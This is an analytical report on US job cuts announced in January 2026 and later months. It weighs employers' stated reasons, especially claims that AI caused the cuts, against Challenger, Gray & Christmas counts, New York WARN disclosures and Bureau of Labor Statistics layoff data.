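Pinterest's shares fell by around 10% on the news, although Andy Challenger said in the January report that the market "appears to be rewarding companies that mention" AI.

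Pinterest expected the restructuring to cost $35 million to $45 million and to finish by about the end of September 2026. It fired two engineers who had built a tool for tracking the layoffs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pinterest cracks down on dissent, fires engineers for an internal layoff tool*, Fortune). A breakdown of the lost jobs by occupation would help show whether AI could have taken over any of the work.

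### Nike was automating and consolidating its warehouses

Nike's 775 job cuts mainly affected workers at its distribution centres in Tennessee and Mississippi. The company told CNBC that it was sharpening its "supply chain footprint", making more use of "advanced technology and automation" and investing in its employees' skills, according to SGB Media's *Nike Cutting 775 Jobs in U.S., Largely at DCs*. Sharpening the footprint probably meant making, storing and shipping goods in fewer or different buildings.

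Nike gave at least two reasons for needing fewer warehouse workers but didn't say how many of the 775 job cuts were due to each.

International Business Times UK's *Nike Axes 775 Warehouse Jobs As Robots Replace Workers* (2026) called automation the "driving force" behind the cuts, although Nike had listed it as one of several changes. KTVU's *Nike plans to cut hundreds of jobs amid automation push* (2026) was more careful, saying only that the cuts came while Nike sought to automate more of its supply chain.

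Nike filed a WARN notice in Tennessee, and 583 of the 775 jobs were at its Memphis sites, with the layoffs due to take effect on 3 April. Unlike Dow's or Pinterest's total, the Memphis figure refers to specific American workplaces and a specific date.

Nike did not mention AI in its statement, and warehouse automation does not necessarily involve AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas listed no January cuts under technological updates, so it must have counted Nike's cuts under AI or another reason, such as restructuring or closing. If it chose AI, Nike's cuts made up about a tenth of the AI total.

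In April, Nike announced another 1,400 job cuts, mostly in technology roles in its global operations team. Chief operating officer Venkatesh Alagirisamy told staff that the company was simplifying its structure and using more advanced automation, according to Bloomberg's *Nike Is Cutting 1,400 Corporate Jobs, Mostly in Technology* (2026). Nike had by then cited automation in cutting office jobs as well as warehouse jobs. AI could plausibly do some of a technology team's work, but the April cuts are not evidence about what happened in the warehouses in January.

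### Autodesk said it was not replacing people with AI

The design-software company Autodesk announced on 22 January that it would cut about 1,000 jobs, or 7% of its workforce, mostly in customer-facing sales teams. In *Organizational update to our employees* (2026), chief executive Andrew Anagnost wrote that the "primary driver" was the completion of a multi-year reorganisation of sales and marketing.

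He then listed three reasons in order of priority: the sales reorganisation, the expansion of the company's AI and cloud products, and changes to corporate departments. He also wrote that the cuts were not driven by "an effort to replace people with AI".

Autodesk's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the notice it filed for investors the same day, describes the cuts as the final phase of "sales and marketing optimization" and doesn't name AI in explaining them. It adds that Autodesk would reinvest part of the savings in its strategic priorities. The letter to staff shows that AI was one of these.

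Reuters' *Autodesk cuts 7% of workforce to redirect investments to AI, cloud* (2026) gave only Autodesk's second reason in its headline, making investment in AI and cloud look like the main purpose of the cuts. Anagnost's letter put more emphasis on sales. Both accounts have some basis, because a company can cut sales jobs for one reason and spend the savings on something else. But Challenger, Gray & Christmas files each cut under its main reason, and Autodesk ranked the sales reorganisation first.

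Autodesk's denial deserves some weight, though the company had an interest in making it. It sells AI tools to architects and engineers, who may worry about their own jobs, and it needed to reassure its remaining employees. But the denial is consistent with Autodesk's other statements. The company had begun the sales reorganisation well before January 2026, and most of the cuts were in the areas the reorganisation was likely to affect.

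Financial trouble doesn't explain the cuts well either, because Autodesk said in the same filing that its sales, profit margin and cash flow for the year would all exceed the top of its forecasts. Its shares rose more than 3% after the announcement. When it cut 1,350 jobs the year before, the company was more willing to say that investing in AI was one purpose of the cuts.

### Citigroup was carrying out a plan from 2024

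In mid-January, news outlets reported that Citigroup was cutting about 1,000 jobs that week. The bank had not officially disclosed the number, according to The Nation's *Citigroup to cut 1,000 jobs this week* (2026). A spokesperson said the changes reflected "workforce, location and skills" and the bank's current needs.

Two days after the first reports, chief executive Jane Fraser sent staff a memo titled "The bar is raised". She demanded better results and an end to old habits, telling employees that "we are not graded on effort" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citigroup CEO Jane Fraser warns of job cuts*). InvestmentNews interpreted the memo as linking the job cuts to the bank's push into automation and AI (*Jane Fraser tells Citi staff ‘we are judged on our results’*, 2026).

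Citigroup linked its job cuts to AI only loosely. It expected automation, AI and simpler processes to reshape its work "over time", according to an article reposted by the Fresno Chamber of Commerce. In that forecast about its future staffing, the bank didn't give AI as the reason 1,000 people had to leave that week.

Citigroup had also decided on its cuts long before. In early 2024, Fraser set out to eliminate up to 20,000 jobs over three years while the bank replaced outdated technology and became more efficient. The bank expected to save $2.5 billion. National Mortgage News' *Citi to cut about 1,000 jobs this week as Fraser trims costs* (2026) reported that it was aiming for about 180,000 employees by the end of 2026, which would require cutting several thousand more jobs and listing its Mexican retail bank on the stock market.

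Citigroup's target was two years old, and AI is not needed to explain why the bank was still working towards it. AI may have made the target easier to reach, since a bank that automates its paperwork can manage with fewer people, and some of the cuts may have resulted from new software.

The Challenger report may not include Citigroup's 1,000 cuts in its January 2026 total. The firm appears to have counted all 20,000 cuts in Citigroup's plan in January 2024, so including part of the plan again would count some jobs twice. The January 2026 total for financial companies, 3,635 cuts, is large enough to include Citigroup's 1,000 but doesn't show whether it does.

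### The five claims compared

The table gives each employer's own wording and the kind of link to AI which that wording supports. The last column is a judgement based on the size of each cut and the firm's practice of choosing one main reason.

| Employer | Jobs cut | What the employer said | Kind of link to AI | Counted under AI? |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Dow | About 4,500 | It would raise earnings "in part by utilizing AI and automation" | Expects AI and other automation to save labour; number of jobs undisclosed | Almost certainly |
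| Pinterest | Fewer than 780 | It was moving resources to "AI-focused roles and teams" | Moves staff and money towards AI work and products | Probably |
| Nike | 775 | It was "accelerating the use of advanced technology and automation" | Other automation, alongside changes to its warehouse network | Unclear |
| Autodesk | About 1,000 | The cuts were not "an effort to replace people with AI" | Mainly a sales reorganisation; some savings pay for AI | Probably not |
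| Citigroup | About 1,000 | "Over time, we can expect automation, AI" and simpler processes to reshape work | Expects AI to change work later; the cuts follow a 2024 plan | Probably not |

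## Which other employers announced cuts, and why?

General Motors laid off 1,140 people at a Detroit factory in January 2026 because it planned to build fewer electric vehicles. Meta cut up to 1,500 jobs that month to move money from virtual reality to wearable devices. Each of these cuts was about 1% of the 108,435 announced in January. Most of the other employers made smaller cuts, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas does not name them. Employers whose names and numbers are public account for about 53% of the January total, or 66% if the firm miscounted Trinity Health's cuts.

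### General Motors and the end of the tax credit

GM announced the Detroit cuts on 29 October 2025, more than two months before they took effect. It planned to cut Factory Zero, which makes electric pickups and SUVs, from two shifts to one in January. That would halve output and eliminate about 1,200 jobs, according to Insurance Journal's *GM to Cut EV, Battery Production and 1,200 Jobs at Michigan Plant* (2025). GM also planned to lay off 550 workers indefinitely at an Ohio battery plant it runs with LG Energy Solution, and about 1,550 temporarily at battery plants in Ohio and Tennessee.

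GM said it was responding to "slower near-term EV adoption and an evolving regulatory environment". Michigan Public's *GM lays off 1,700 workers at plants in Michigan and Ohio* (2025) explains that, until 30 September, buyers could claim a federal tax credit of $7,500 on a new electric vehicle and up to $4,000 on a used one. A week before the announcement, chief executive Mary Barra gave "the end of the federal consumer incentives" as one reason to expect much lower sales. GM had lobbied for part of the regulatory change, the looser emissions rules, which put less pressure on carmakers to sell electric vehicles. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers union, criticised the cuts because GM had just raised its profit forecast for the year to $13 billion.

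On 20 November, GM filed a WARN notice for 1,140 permanent layoffs starting 5 January, according to CBS News' *General Motors invoking 1,140 layoffs at Detroit's Factory Zero*. Three weeks earlier, a company official had called the layoffs temporary. Burke (2026) put the number at "more than 1,100" in *GM cuts more than 1,100 jobs at Detroit-area EV plant*, a 7 January report for a local radio station.

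Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed exactly 1,100 of January's cuts to the end of the tax credit. These are probably the Detroit layoffs. The firm may have taken the number from a news report like Burke's, since the state notice listed 1,140.

If so, the January total includes a cut that GM had announced in October, and the firm may have counted it twice. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) attributes 5,146 of that month's cuts to the tax credit, which brought the year's total for that reason to 7,539. By the end of December that total was 7,648, so the firm added only 109 in November and December and cannot have added GM's 1,140 under that reason when the company filed its notice. Either it counted the layoffs in both October and January, or it counted them only in January, three months late. A double count is more likely, because GM's October announcement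 was national news. Removing the 1,100 would lower January's total by 1%.

Databases of state notices can contain the same error. WARN Firehose's *WARN Act Layoffs in Detroit, Michigan* lists the 1,140 workers twice, under the November filing date and under 5 January, when the layoffs took effect.

The firm could also have filed GM's cuts under falling demand. In the WARN notice, GM blamed a production change "required to adapt to slower near-term EV adoption". Losing the tax credit affects GM only by making customers less willing to buy, so the two reasons overlap. The firm listed 2,172 cuts under falling demand in January, well above the 2025 average of about 820 a month. Moving GM's cuts there would have raised the January figure by half and left no cuts under the tax credit.

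Demand stayed weak after the layoffs. S&P Global's *General Motors extends Factory ZERO EV plant shutdown amid weaker demand* reported that GM stopped production at Factory Zero from 16 March to 13 April, affecting 1,300 workers. Union leaders had told Burke that the January layoffs cut the local union's membership by roughly half, which is consistent with about 1,300 workers remaining.

By June GM had installed about 50 robots that work beside people and help attach body panels. James Cotton, the local union's president, said the robots were taking members' jobs, and the union filed grievances. GM said the robots improved safety and ergonomics and kept the plant "flexible and competitive", according to Carscoops' *GM Added 50 Robots To A Plant Where It Just Laid Off* (2026).

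The robots probably did not cause the January layoffs. GM was cutting a whole shift because it planned to build half as many vehicles, and each robot would have had to replace about 23 people to account for all 1,140 jobs. The robots could still reduce the number of workers GM needs if production recovers.

### Meta's move from virtual reality to wearable devices

Meta began cutting jobs on 13 January in Reality Labs, the division that develops its virtual-reality products. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, set out the plan in an internal post. Bloomberg's *Meta Begins Job Cuts as It Shifts From Metaverse to AI Devices* (2026) puts the cuts at more than 1,000, or roughly 10% of the division's 15,000 employees. PYMNTS's *Meta Cuts 10% of Metaverse Staff Amid Shift to AI-Powered Wearables* gives 1,500, which is exactly 10%. The percentage applies to the whole division, so some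 of the jobs may have been outside the United States.

A Meta spokesperson said the company was moving investment from the metaverse, its name for shared virtual worlds, towards wearables, and would spend the savings on expanding its wearables business in 2026 (KTVU, *Meta cuts over 1,000 jobs in major metaverse retreat*, 2026). Meta gave up some work to pay for other work, much as Pinterest did that month.

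The statement doesn't mention AI, but Bloomberg described the new products as AI wearables, so the firm could have counted Meta's 1,500 cuts under either restructuring or AI. Either category is large enough to include them. Restructuring has 4,044 other cuts if Amazon's are counted there. AI has at least 1,569 left after Dow, Pinterest and Nike, and Meta's would account for nearly all of those. Even if the firm counted Meta's cuts under AI, the reason would be a decision to develop AI products, and there is no sign that AI had taken over the dismissed employees' work.

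Meta made a much larger cut that spring. It eliminated about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its entire workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees to different work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).

Meta, Autodesk and Pinterest account for up to 3,280 of the 6,291 technology job cuts announced by companies other than Amazon. All three are based in California, but announced job cuts across all industries in the state fell 30%, from 11,862 in January 2025 to 8,286 in January 2026.

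### Closings

Closings of stores, units and departments accounted for 12,738 cuts, and the firm doesn't name the employers. Amazon's closure of its Fresh and Go stores fits this description, but the roughly 400 jobs lost in Washington State would be only 3% of these cuts.

Closings accounted for about as many job cuts in January as in December, when CME Group put the number at 12,949. Both months were below the 2025 average, since the firm attributed 191,480 cuts to closings that year, or about 16,000 a month. Closings were the leading reason for cuts in December, at 36% of the total, but made up only 12% in January because UPS and Amazon had raised the total so much. No employer cited bankruptcy in January, whereas the firm attributed 38,883 cuts to it in 2025.

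The closings were probably spread over many employers. WARN Firehose's *US Layoffs* marks only one of the ten largest layoffs in the first week of January as a closure. It was at Giant in Coopersburg, Pennsylvania, where 293 people were to lose their jobs.

### Industries that rose and fell

January 2025 was not a typical month for some industries, so the table below also gives a monthly average for January to October 2025, calculated from the firm's October report.

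| Industry | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change | Monthly average, January–October 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aerospace and defence | 82 | 2,751 | +2,669 | 328 |
| Apparel | 633 | 2,055 | +1,422 | 375 |
| Retail | 6,419 | 3,193 | −3,226 | 8,866 |
| Automotive | 4,549 | 2,635 | −1,914 | 2,615 |
| Finance | 4,529 | 3,635 | −894 | 4,897 |

Aerospace and defence companies announced nearly as many cuts in January 2026 as the 3,278 they announced in the first ten months of 2025. But 2025 was a quiet year for the industry, which had announced 18,465 cuts in October 2024 alone. The firm doesn't say which companies made the January cuts. Total cuts rose from 247 to 1,437 in Virginia and from 121 to 1,222 in Connecticut, and both states have large defence contractors, but this is only a weak clue because the firm doesn't divide its state totals by industry.

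Nike's 775 cuts probably account for about half of the rise in apparel job cuts. Without them, the industry would have had 1,280, still twice as many as a year earlier. The firm may have counted Nike's cuts in Oregon, where Nike is based and where total cuts rose from 56 to 1,971. It listed no cuts in Mississippi, although some of the affected warehouse workers were there.

Retail had the largest fall of the five industries, and its January 2026 figure was also far below its usual level in 2025. The automotive figure was almost exactly average, so its 42% fall mainly reflects an unusually high January 2025. GM's 1,100 cuts make up much of the 2026 automotive figure, but GM had announced them earlier. Excluding them would reduce the industry's total to 1,535, about a third of the January 2025 total.

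Announced job cuts in finance may have fallen only because the firm left out Citigroup's 1,000 cuts, having already counted them in 2024. Including them would bring the industry's total to 4,635, slightly more than in January 2025. Finance had the fifth-most cuts of any industry in January. CBS News ranked media fifth, but media had only 510 cuts and was 22nd.

### How much can be traced to named employers

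In its January report, Challenger, Gray & Christmas links specific cuts only to UPS, Amazon and Dow. Company announcements and news reports give figures for twelve more employers, six of them in health care. Trinity Health is listed separately below because its figure is the suspected miscount, not a number the company announced.

| Source of the cuts | Number | Share of January total |
|---|---:|---:|
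| UPS, Amazon and Dow | 50,500 | 47% |
| Meta, GM, Autodesk, Citigroup, Pinterest and Nike | Up to 6,155 | 6% |
| Six hospital and health care employers | About 670 | 1% |
| Trinity Health, if the firm applied 10.5% to its whole workforce | 13,965 | 13% |
| All other employers | About 37,000 | 34% |

The traced share is a maximum because the firm may have left out Citigroup or used a lower number for Meta. If the firm counted Trinity's cuts correctly, the untraced cuts rise to about 51,000, or 47% of the total.

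State notices can identify more employers, but they don't show which cuts the firm counted in January. WARN Firehose's list for the first week of January includes 516 layoffs at the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb in New Jersey and 406 at Dependable Home Healthcare in Minnesota. Yet the firm recorded only 377 pharmaceutical cuts nationwide and 282 cuts in all in Minnesota for the whole month. It may have counted these layoffs earlier or missed them.

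The dates in such lists are also unreliable. WARN Firehose shows 4,229 affected workers in New Jersey for that week, more than twice the 1,980 in the state's listings for all of January. As with GM, some entries may be listed under the date the layoffs took effect.

The remaining cuts were probably spread across hundreds of announcements. The firm tracked nearly 450 plans in October 2025 and just under 400 in September. If January had about 400, and the Trinity explanation is right, the untraced plans averaged just under 100 jobs each. Some may have been much larger, but based on the industry totals, no unidentified employer can have announced more than 3,635 cuts, the total for finance, unless the firm split that employer's cuts between industries.

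## How far can employers' stated reasons be trusted?

Employers' statements about AI are fair evidence of what managers planned and how they wanted to present it, but weak evidence that AI had taken over anyone's work. The 7,624 announced cuts attributed to AI in January 2026 probably overstate how many of those jobs AI was already doing. The figure could also understate AI's full effect on employment, because it leaves out jobs that companies never filled.

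### Why employers might exaggerate AI's role

Fortune (2026) described AI-washing as falsely attributing job cuts to AI. A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may be tempted to say it is reorganising around AI, because that makes the cuts look planned and avoids admitting a mistake or a weakness.

Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, suspected that some companies were attributing job cuts to AI to try to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*). Its briefing was dated 7 January 2026, three weeks before Amazon, UPS and Dow announced their cuts. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School told Fortune that employers mention AI because they think investors want to hear it. He said share prices used to rise on news of job cuts, so some firms announced layoffs that they never made, until investors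 noticed and stopped rewarding them.

Software companies had a particular reason to talk about AI in 2026. Investors feared that AI would hurt these companies, and the shares of many that were cutting jobs had fallen sharply, The Irish Times reported. A researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute told the newspaper that many cuts were an attempt to "impress" investors. When the workplace-software company Atlassian announced 1,600 job cuts in March, it said the savings would pay for more spending on AI, which could be true even if AI had replaced none of those workers.

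An employer that has replaced staff with AI should be able to name the system that does their work. But few companies announcing AI-related layoffs had a mature AI system that could fill the roles effectively, according to a report described by Tom's Hardware.

### Did investors reward companies that named AI?

Andy Challenger said in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January* (2026) that the market appeared to be rewarding companies that mentioned AI. Share price moves around the January announcements give his claim little support. Pinterest's shares fell by around 10% after it said it was moving resources to AI, and Dow's also fell. Shares in Autodesk, which denied that it was replacing people with AI, rose by more than 3%.

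Other news could explain all three movements. Dow was also reporting lower sales, Autodesk expected to beat its own forecasts, and investors may have taken Pinterest's cuts as a sign that it was losing advertising to larger rivals. Later in the year, Block and Cisco shares rose significantly after the companies announced job cuts, but both companies also announced changes of strategy.

The share prices of three companies show only that mentioning AI when cutting jobs doesn't guarantee a rise. They can't rule out AI-washing, because managers choose their words before they know how investors will react. A proper test of whether investors reward the mention of AI would compare many job cuts of similar size, some blamed on AI and some not, after allowing for other news.

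### What Oxford Economics found

Oxford Economics compared the Challenger report's AI figures with the wider labour market. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers attributed nearly 55,000 cuts to AI, less than 5% of all the cuts they announced, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions. In a typical month, 1.5 million to 1.8 million American workers lose their jobs for any reason, so the cuts attributed to AI over those 11 months equalled about one day's normal job losses.

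The firm then looked at productivity. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth should be speeding up, because each remaining worker would be producing more, but it had recently slowed. Lichtenberg reported that the firm had concluded AI use was still "experimental in nature", though it accepted that new technologies often take years to raise productivity.

This is good evidence against mass replacement by the end of 2025, but it can't show whether the count of 55,000 was accurate. The United States has roughly 160 million employees. If AI took over 55,000 of their jobs and output stayed the same, output per worker would rise by about 0.03%, which is too little to distinguish from normal variation.

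Oxford Economics nevertheless thought the AI figures were more likely too high than too low, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI’s Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared*. That judgement is based on employers' motives for citing AI, but employers also have motives for not mentioning it.

### Why the count could be too low

Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a personnel software company, told Bloomberg that attributing a layoff to AI carried "real reputational risk", according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Customers may object, and the remaining staff may wonder who will be next. Andy Challenger said in his firm's July report that naming AI can win over investors "while pushing current and prospective employees away".

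In October 2025, Amazon's Beth Galetti brought up AI in her message to employees about job cuts, while Andy Jassy told analysts that AI was not really driving them. Another company might do the reverse, stressing AI to investors and playing it down to staff, so the audience is a poor guide to which of a company's statements to believe.

AI can also reduce employment without any announcement. Suppose 150 people resign in a year from a customer-service department of 1,000, and new AI software lets the company leave their posts empty. The department shrinks by 15%, but the Challenger report includes none of those jobs unless the company announces a plan to cut them.

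Ryan Nunn, research director of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, said in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear* that hiring in finance and insurance had softened a little as those industries adopted AI. But he said it had also softened across the economy, so AI may not be the cause. Studies have also found relatively high layoff rates at large companies that adopted AI, and a greater effect on people early in their careers, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. But companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that make them more likely to cut jobs, such as having hired more during the pandemic.

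Listing each cut under a single reason can make the AI count too high or too low. AI's share of the January total could have been from 3% to 22%, depending only on how the firm classified the cuts at Dow and Amazon.

By July 2026, the firm had only ever attributed 39 health care job cuts to AI, all at a Californian company that provides medical care remotely. Blumenfeld also quoted Andy Challenger as saying that AI-related cuts had been limited outside technology. AI may indeed have led to fewer cuts in other industries, or technology companies may be more willing to mention it.

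### What employers told New York State

New York was the first state to ask employers directly whether automation contributed to their layoffs. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the change in January 2025, and since that March the state's WARN form has included a checkbox for layoffs to which "technological innovation or automation" contributed, according to the National Law Review. Employers that tick it must name the technology, such as AI or robotics. Businesses with 50 or more employees must file the form 90 days before a mass layoff.

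*No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* reports that more than 160 companies filed layoff notices in roughly the first 11 months after the state added a box for "technological innovation or automation" to the form, and none ticked it.

This is the best evidence that employers' public statements exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. New York accounted for 9% of all job cuts in the Challenger report in 2025. The same share of the AI cuts would be about 5,000 jobs. The true number could be much lower, because AI cuts are concentrated in technology companies, many of them based elsewhere, and the WARN form covers only larger layoffs. Still, some of the companies that publicly blamed AI would probably have filed a notice in New York.

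The National Law Review offered two explanations for the result. Either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or it was and employers were not reporting it. The second must be at least partly right for technology in general. The question covers every kind of automation, and an employer should tick the box even if technology was only a minor cause. It would be surprising if robots, software and AI had contributed to none of the layoffs at 160 companies. Employers also have a reason to leave the box blank, because ticking it invites questions from unions and reporters, and they will probably hear nothing more if they don't.

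However, some employers could talk about AI in public and still leave the box blank in good faith, because they cut staff to pay for AI or expected it to save labour later. The Challenger report could still count such cuts under AI, so the New York result mostly casts doubt on whether the report's AI category measures workers replaced by AI. It provides little evidence about whether companies were lying about their plans.

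### The AI category before and after January

Employers attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI in 2025, more than half of them in October. Challenger, Gray & Christmas listed 31,039 that month and only 142 in December. Amazon also announced 14,000 cuts in October, in a message that mentioned AI. If Challenger listed those under AI and Amazon's 16,000 January cuts under restructuring, it put two parts of the same reorganisation in different categories.

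The table below follows the AI category through 2026. The figures for February and for August and September are calculated from the firm's running totals.

| Month in 2026 | AI cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7% |
| February | 4,680 | 48,307 | 10% |
| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
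| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August and September | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| **Total** | **142,393** | **692,510** | **21%** |

AI became the leading stated reason for job cuts in March and remained so through July, according to the running news stream in Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2025). May's figure was the highest since the firm began tracking AI in 2023. By the end of November, the year's total was 160% higher than in the same period of 2025, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026).

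The monthly figures are too erratic to track how much work AI can do. Job cuts that employers attributed to AI fell by 97% between May and October, although AI did not become less capable in that time. The changes depend largely on which big companies announce cuts in a given month and what reasons they give.

In November, technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts, so at least 14,043 of the cuts attributed to AI came from other industries. Andy Challenger said consumer-products makers and insurers were now citing AI and tying it to "long-term plans for how the work gets done", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). One of those plans was probably Procter & Gamble's, which relies on automation and runs until 2030. Cuts in its home state, Ohio, rose by 14,410 from a year earlier. If most of those were Procter & Gamble's and the company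 attributed them to AI, its four-year plan accounts for about two-thirds of November's AI-attributed cuts.

### More replacement, or more willingness to name AI?

The rise in job cuts attributed to AI probably reflects both more cuts caused by AI and employers' greater willingness to name it. The greater willingness explains a good part of the rise. In 2025, Challenger, Gray & Christmas listed 20,219 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", its category for vaguer announcements. Its tables show none in that category from January to May 2026, and in July it added the 12 nursing jobs at Montefiore. If it added few others by November, counting the "possibly AI" cuts in both years lowers the year-over-year increase through November from 160% to about 90%.

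Changes in the technology industry support the same conclusion. From January to October, employers attributed 72,987 more cuts to AI than in the same months of 2025. But technology companies, which cited AI the most, announced only 30,342 more cuts in total. The other 42,645 must have come from other industries, or from technology companies blaming AI for cuts they would previously have explained differently. Financial technology firms probably account for around 10,000 of these, which leaves more than 30,000 to explain.

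Some of those 30,000 could reflect a real change in why companies cut jobs. By 2026 technology companies may have finished correcting their pandemic over-hiring and begun cutting jobs because of AI, which would raise the AI figure without raising the industry's total. The comparison can't distinguish this from a change in wording.

Job cuts can also be linked to AI without AI replacing the workers. CFO Brew quoted a labour-market specialist who said many of the layoffs were about "resource reallocation", with companies cutting one product to spend more on another that uses AI. Finance chiefs surveyed for a National Bureau of Economic Research study expected their staff to shift from routine clerical work towards skilled technical roles. These were expectations, so they don't show how many clerical jobs AI had already removed.

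Elena Magrini, an economist at the job-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October that she saw no sign of AI replacing workers "en masse". She advised employers to start with a specific business problem and measure whether AI solves it better than the existing method. An employer that had done this would have figures to support its claim about AI.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reported in December 2026. That is about 8% more than the Challenger report's total of 193,226 for 2023 through October 2026. Goldman may have included some of the "possibly AI" cuts, since adding those from 2025 would bring the Challenger figure to 213,445. The similarity between the totals doesn't make companies' explanations more credible, because both totals rely on those explanations and will be too high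 if companies overstate AI's role.

### Proposals to make employers disclose AI's role

New York's checkbox was already in force in January 2026. On 16 January, State Senator Cooney introduced a bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), that would go further by writing the requirement into the state's WARN law. It would require employers to disclose when AI or automation was a factor in workforce reductions. The bill was referred on introduction to the Senate's labour committee, the first stage before a vote.

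A clearer legal duty might lead more employers to answer carefully, but it wouldn't settle what counts as a factor. Dow could say AI was a factor because it was part of the company's plan, or say it wasn't because the company had not yet chosen which jobs to cut. Employers would give more useful answers if they were asked which tasks AI had taken over and when they began using it.

New York lawmakers have also proposed requiring employers to estimate each year how many positions they left unfilled because of automation. The lawmakers would tie state grants and tax benefits to compliance, according to *New York requires companies to disclose AI role in mass layoffs*. The estimates would cover jobs that disappear without a layoff, which neither WARN notices nor the Challenger report can count. But employers would have to guess how many people they would have hired without the technology, and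 outsiders would find that guess very hard to check.

Blumenfeld reported that Andy Challenger expects employers to word their announcements more carefully as regulation takes shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. The number of cuts attributed to AI could then fall even if AI was replacing more people.

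## Did the announced cuts show up in official labour data?

The job cuts announced in January 2026 barely showed up in official labour data. Employers laid off or discharged 1,660,000 people that month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). That was fewer than in January 2025 and the fewest in any month of the first half of 2026. New unemployment claims stayed low, and transportation companies as a group added jobs in the spring while UPS was cutting them. Layoffs did rise in the information industry, which includes much of the software business, but they were already high before Amazon's January cuts took effect.

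### How 108,435 compares with an ordinary month

The 108,435 announced cuts equal 6.5% of January's layoffs, or about two days' worth. The proportion was similar in 2025, when employers announced about 1.2 million cuts and laid off 21.2 million people, according to the bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* for January.

Most layoffs are not reported in the news. The JOLTS figure includes people fired for poor conduct, seasonal workers whose season has ended and workers suspended without pay for more than a week. Almost three-quarters of private-sector layoffs in January were at workplaces with fewer than 250 employees, and 1% were at those with 5,000 or more. Each site counts as a separate workplace, so a small UPS depot is a small workplace in these figures.

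The survey also can't detect a change as small as 108,435. The bureau estimates national layoffs from a sample of about 21,000 workplaces, and a monthly change must be at least 237,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026). That is more than twice the increase that would have occurred if every announced cut had been an extra American layoff in the same month. The bureau first estimated about 1,631,000 layoffs for January and later revised that up by 29,000, nearly as many as UPS announced.

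| Month | Layoffs, 2025 | Layoffs, 2026 | Announced cuts, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 1,738,000 | 1,660,000 | 108,435 |
| February | 1,867,000 | 1,714,000 | 48,307 |
| March | 1,595,000 | 1,884,000 | 60,620 |
| April | 1,818,000 | 1,667,000 | 83,387 |
| May | 1,671,000 | 1,761,000 | 97,006 |
| June | 1,843,000 | 1,785,000 | 45,849 |
| **Total** | **10,532,000** | **10,471,000** | **443,604** |

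Layoffs over the six months were 0.6% lower than a year earlier. The figures for April to June 2026 are the revised ones from the bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* for July.

The rise in layoffs in March is only weak evidence of a delayed effect of the January announcements. Layoffs were 170,000 higher than in February, but professional and business services, a group that includes law firms, consultancies and temporary staffing agencies, accounted for 133,000 of the increase. The increase was also too small to be statistically significant, and layoffs fell back in April.

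### Transportation, information, health care and chemicals

The industry categories in official labour data don't exactly match those in the Challenger report. The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines transportation with warehousing and utilities, and its layoff tables group chemicals with food, paper and other products under nondurable goods manufacturing. It also classifies workplaces rather than companies, so Amazon's offices and warehouses can fall under different industries.

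The last column of the table below shows the number of people hired minus the number who left a job, a rough measure of the change in payrolls.

| Official industry | Cuts announced in January | Average monthly layoffs, January–June | Hires minus departures, March–June |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transportation, warehousing and utilities | 31,243 (transportation) | 124,000 | +71,000 |
| Information | 22,291 (technology) | 53,000 | −31,000 |
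| Health care and social assistance | 17,107 | 158,000 | +94,000 |
| Nondurable goods manufacturing | 4,701 (chemicals) | 46,000 | −12,000 |

In transportation, announced job cuts rose in January, but the bureau first estimated that layoffs fell by 55,000 from December, a statistically significant drop. One likely reason is that employers had hired fewer temporary workers for the holidays. The bureau adjusts its figures for the usual January layoffs, so adjusted layoffs fall when fewer temporary workers than usual lose their jobs. UPS cut 15,000 seasonal positions in 2025, so it may have helped lower the industry's official layoffs in the same month that it announced 30,000 job cuts.

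Even 30,000 layoffs at UPS in a single month would not have been statistically significant, because layoffs in the industry have to change by at least 33,000 to be significant.

The information industry is the exception. Its layoffs averaged 53,000 a month in the first half of 2026, compared with 39,000 in both April and July 2025. The industry lost jobs every month from March to June, and its job openings fell from 134,000 in April 2025 to 82,000 a year later. This fits the rise in announced technology cuts over the year, but Amazon's January announcement can't have started the rise in layoffs. Information layoffs had already reached 50,000 in January, and Amazon's departures in Washington State were not due to begin until 28 April. In May, the first full month of those departures, the industry's layoffs fell to 44,000.

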